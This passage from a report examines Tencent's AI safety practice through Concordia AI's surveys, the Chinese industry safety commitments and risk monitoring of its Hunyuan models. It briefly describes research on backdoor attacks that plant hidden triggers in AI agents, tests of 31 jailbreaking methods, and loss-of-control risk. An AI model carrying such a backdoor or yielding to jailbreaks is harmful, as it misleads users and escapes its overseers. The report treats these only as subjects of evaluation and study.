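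A model's country of origin was a poor guide to its results. Chinese and Western models both preferred truth to loyalty, the long term to the short term and, perhaps surprisingly for the Western ones, the community to the individual. The priorities of Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese model GLM-4-Air stayed fairly steady, while those of Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek fluctuated. In both the American and the Chinese survey tests, the models represented people under 29 poorly.

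The clearest statistical result compares two non-Chinese model families. Models from the French company Mistral matched human answers better than Llama 3 did, with an average misalignment of 0.93 against 1.28 on the American survey and 0.92 against 1.35 on the Chinese one. Other figures need more caution because one table lists identical scores for two different Llama models, and again for two Qwen-based models of different sizes. The same table shows that extra training raised a Llama model's score from 0.765 to 0.812, a gain of about 6 percent, but the text gives the gain as 34.3 percent.

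Liu and colleagues tested more than 20 models, including Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, but they don't name Hunyuan in their methods or results. They drew heavily on earlier papers, so the omission may reflect which models those papers had used. Tencent gained no favourable ranking from the event it paid for. Another paper in the volume, by Christopher Foster of the University of Manchester, discusses Hunyuan but focuses on Tencent's approach to open source. It is still unknown how Hunyuan would handle the same dilemmas as Qwen or GPT-4o.

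## Concordia AI's reports and the evidence on practice

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, has tested Hunyuan for dangerous capabilities but not for values. It has also published four editions of *State of AI Safety in China*, an English-language survey of Chinese regulation, research, expert opinion and company practice. The survey draws mostly on published documents, so it is a better guide to what companies disclose than to what happens inside them.

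### Four editions of the survey

The second edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) covers frontier AI risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable general models or from narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. Concordia mostly leaves out the security side of 安全, a word that means both "safety" and "security". It includes the use of AI for cyberattacks or weapons and attacks that trick a model into misbehaving, but not the protection of training data or of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training).

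Much of ARCC falls outside this definition, including the clauses on access, fairness and privacy, so Tencent could keep all of those promises and still look inactive in Concordia's survey. The ARCC principle closest to the definition is "controllable", under which the Tencent Research Institute urged precaution about superintelligence.

In the first edition, published in October 2023, Concordia concluded that Chinese labs had "largely adopted a passive approach" to self-governance of frontier risks. Many had issued ethics principles since 2018, but these did not deal specifically with the safety of frontier models. The tests labs reported mostly measured truthfulness and toxic content. The executive summary names no company, but the criticism largely fits ARCC, which has no tests or thresholds. The criticism is a little unfair to Jason Si, who wrote his essay a year before GPT-3 and mentioned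 superintelligence in it.

In May 2024, Concordia's Zhou, Ng and Tse wrote that companies' internal ethics and governance practices were still "largely a black box", but that reports by Alibaba and Tencent indicated a growing understanding of frontier AI risks. Concordia knew of no earlier major report on the subject from a Chinese lab. For Tencent, it cited the full chapter on value alignment in the January 2024 report. In that chapter, the Tencent team discussed the resources that OpenAI was giving to "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people, and research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise models whose work people can't easily check.

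This finding concerns what Tencent's researchers knew. OpenAI's spending on alignment doesn't show how much Tencent spent, and Concordia gives no figure for Tencent. It does report a claim by an executive at Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff on Ant's large models worked on ethics. Concordia could not verify this, but found partial support in Ant employees' leading role in writing an international standard for testing the security of language models. There is similar but weaker evidence for Tencent, which was one of many companies, including Google, OpenAI and Baidu, whose staff wrote or reviewed that standard or a companion one on generative AI applications.

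Tencent appears once in the chapter on technical research. Researchers from Tencent's WeChat AI and Peking University studied backdoor attacks on AI agents, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger that later makes the agent misbehave. The attacks often worked on agents that shop online or operate software tools. ByteDance did better on Concordia's measure because its Responsible AI team joined the list of key research groups, which required a senior researcher with at least three frontier safety papers in about a year. DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had recently explained the safety measures behind new models, although none of them reported tests for the more extreme risks. Tencent in 2024 was therefore well informed about AI safety but published less evidence of its own work than some rivals.

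Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the 2024 edition, also gave a talk, *AI Policy in China*, based on the survey. She arranged Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. A company's own principles would come below the lowest layer.

A third edition followed in 2025. Concordia released the fourth on 14 July 2026, according to the archive of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the main research figures. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025 and an average of nearly 15 a month in the 2024 edition. The number of key research groups had grown from 11 to 28, with 20 at universities and the other eight at companies and state laboratories. Shanghai AI Lab had co-authored about a tenth of the papers. China's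 safety research has grown substantially since Concordia called company practice a black box, but most of the growth is outside the companies and can't be credited to Tencent.

Concordia disclosed in the 2024 edition that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said that none of this work was related to the report and that it takes no money from governments or political groups. It did not name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Tencent was a client. Concordia also serves as deputy chief expert on the safety governance committee of the AIIA, the industry alliance where Tencent is a vice-chair. These ties give it a reason to be polite about large Chinese companies, but they also help it learn things that a foreign institute would miss. Concordia has still criticized the companies it advises, describing them as a "black box".

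### The safety commitments of December 2024

In December 2024 the AIIA published AI safety commitments with the names of 17 companies attached. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* confirms that Tencent was one of them, along with Alibaba and DeepSeek. The commitments are therefore better evidence than the alliance's 2019 draft pledge, which Tencent may never have signed.

The companies promised to set up safety teams, manage risks over a model's whole life, test their models by red-teaming, and protect data and infrastructure. They also promised to be more open about their models' abilities and limits, and to research frontier safety. The text closely resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul that May. Tencent did not sign the Seoul commitments, so the AIIA text was the first promise of this kind that it made jointly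 with competitors.

A slightly expanded version of the commitments, with a little more on frontier risks and international cooperation, followed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025. It appeared under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The founding members listed in Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks, including the academy behind the AIIA. Some important companies, including DeepSeek, were missing from this second round of commitments.

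Little is known about compliance. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* states that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul text have fulfilled their commitments, but Tencent is not a signatory.

The promise of openness is the easiest for an outsider to check. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies, including Tencent, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found a published safety result for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which draws on a Reuters story. Only nine had a result by the day of launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

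These numbers are a poor measure of compliance with the 2024 commitments because they include models from years before anyone signed. They may also make the companies look worse than they are, since a company can test a model and keep the result private. The published summary does not give Tencent's share of the 31. Tencent wrote in its report on 2025 that its staff jointly review models before launch. If companies like Tencent do this routinely, they almost never publish the findings.

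CAICT, the academy behind the AIIA, also runs safety tests with the alliance that could in principle fill the gap. According to Ding's newsletter issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies register their models, which are tested in June and July, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicises the results. But participation is voluntary and most of the reported results have been anonymous, so a reader may learn how Chinese models perform as a group but not how Hunyuan did.

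### What the companies meant by safety

Foreign analysts disagree about what Tencent and the other companies promised. Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in January 2025, saw the AIIA commitments as a sign that Chinese developers were converging with Western ones. The companies mattered because they made capable models. Singer quoted Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, who had written in November 2024 that Hunyuan was "by some measures" world class and possibly the best model then available with open weights, which anyone can download. If the makers of such models accept the same duties as their American competitors, an international agreement on AI safety becomes easier to imagine.

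The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objected to this way of reading Chinese policy. In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), published six months later, it argued that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the one familiar to Western researchers, because "safety" in Chinese policy includes political control of what a model says. A Chinese company that promises to test its model for safety may mean testing whether the chatbot avoids forbidden topics.

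The rules that Tencent works under support the China Media Project's assessment. Zhou, Ng and Tse point out that China's first national standard on generative AI security, finalised in February 2024, mentions deception, self-replication and help with weapons as long-term risks but contains no concrete measures against them. Its content measures are more precise, requiring developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data, of which 96 percent must comply. Concordia's review of 2024 in *AI Safety in China* describes the registration process for public AI services as something like a licensing system, with tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Tencent has to go through such checks regardless of any voluntary commitments it signs.

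The AIIA's own benchmark was similar in 2024. It mostly covered content and data security, but also tested whether a model asked for rights or showed "anti-humanity tendencies". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. This evidence isn't specific to Tencent, but it makes the narrow reading of the commitments more plausible for any company that doesn't publish its tests.

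Singer still has a point about the text, since companies that cared only about censorship would have little reason to promise red-teaming and research on frontier safety. Tencent's January 2024 report also shows that its staff had studied the international literature on alignment. Both readings can be true of the same company, which may test a model for forbidden opinions because the law requires it and for help with weapons because its researchers worry about that too. Tencent could largely resolve the question of its own motives by publishing a list of what it tests for.

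Concordia's reports tend to support Singer's side. They leave out content control to concentrate on frontier risks, which makes Chinese safety work look smaller than it is, but also more like its Western equivalent. Concordia and Singer are not entirely independent of each other, since he and Ng both contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a multinational review of the science.

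### How Hunyuan performed in Concordia's tests

Concordia tests models itself for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, rather than relying on what companies write. The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers in China and elsewhere, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Each model receives a capability score, based on what it knows and can do, and a safety score, based on measures such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines these into a Risk Index, in which capable models with weak safeguards come out worst.

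Hunyuan was among the models tested. In its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia singled out the family for a steep rise in biological risk over the previous year. The biological risk of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax also rose at first but then fell, while that of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude stayed low throughout.

The summary gives no score for Hunyuan, and a steep rise from a low starting point could still leave a model below its rivals. The cause of the rise is also uncertain. Concordia found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were far more capable than others but no safer. A developer could therefore raise its Risk Index by making a more capable model without changing its safeguards.

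Weak safeguards were common. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the time, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent of the time. Another test used 31 jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80, so Hunyuan did not.

Benchmarks like these are indirect measures of risk. Someone who gets an answer about a laboratory procedure is still far from making a weapon, and although four of the tested models beat human experts at correcting such procedures, no known disaster has followed. The finding is more serious for a model with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies and Tencent can't recall them.

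Concordia's 2025 result comes closer to a test of Tencent's practice than any other outside evidence on its AI. It concerns one of the main risks that ARCC's "controllable" principle should cover, and Concordia had no obvious commercial reason to reach an unwelcome conclusion about a large Chinese company. However, the result describes earlier Hunyuan models and may not hold for the current ones. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the field while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

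### Ethics committees and a shareholder's requests

China has had national rules on ethics reviews for science and technology, including AI, since 2023. Concordia noted in 2024 that little information had emerged about how companies carried out these reviews. A draft regulation from August 2025 called for ethics reviews of AI that could endanger people or sway public opinion, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), which describes an English translation of the draft. In April 2026 new rules required companies to have ethics committees.

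The draft's public opinion criterion is broad enough to cover a company with a chatbot and a social network the size of WeChat. It also supports the China Media Project's argument, since it lists influence on opinion alongside physical danger as a reason for an ethics review.

Tencent has disclosed its AI Technical Committee, but has not presented it as the kind of ethics committee the rules require. The two roles overlap, and Tencent might give both to the same people. But an ethics review should be able to conclude that a secure, well-built product is still a bad idea, and technical leads from the business groups that want to launch the product may not be the best people to make that judgment. Tencent published its report on 2025 in the same month as the new rules, so its report on 2026 will be its first real opportunity to describe a committee set up under them.

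Shareholders have also pressed Tencent. In 2025, six years after its first meeting with Federated Hermes, Tencent formalised the kind of AI principles the investor had asked for.

The account of the engagement comes from Federated Hermes, which sells this kind of work to clients and benefits when a company's progress looks like the result of its meetings. During those six years Tencent also faced new Chinese regulations, the Sustainalytics downgrade and the example of its competitors. Federated Hermes may have helped to turn a researcher's essay into company policy, but Tencent would probably have adopted some principles anyway. Federated Hermes's requests concerned disclosure and principles, so Tencent could satisfy them without changing how it tests Hunyuan.
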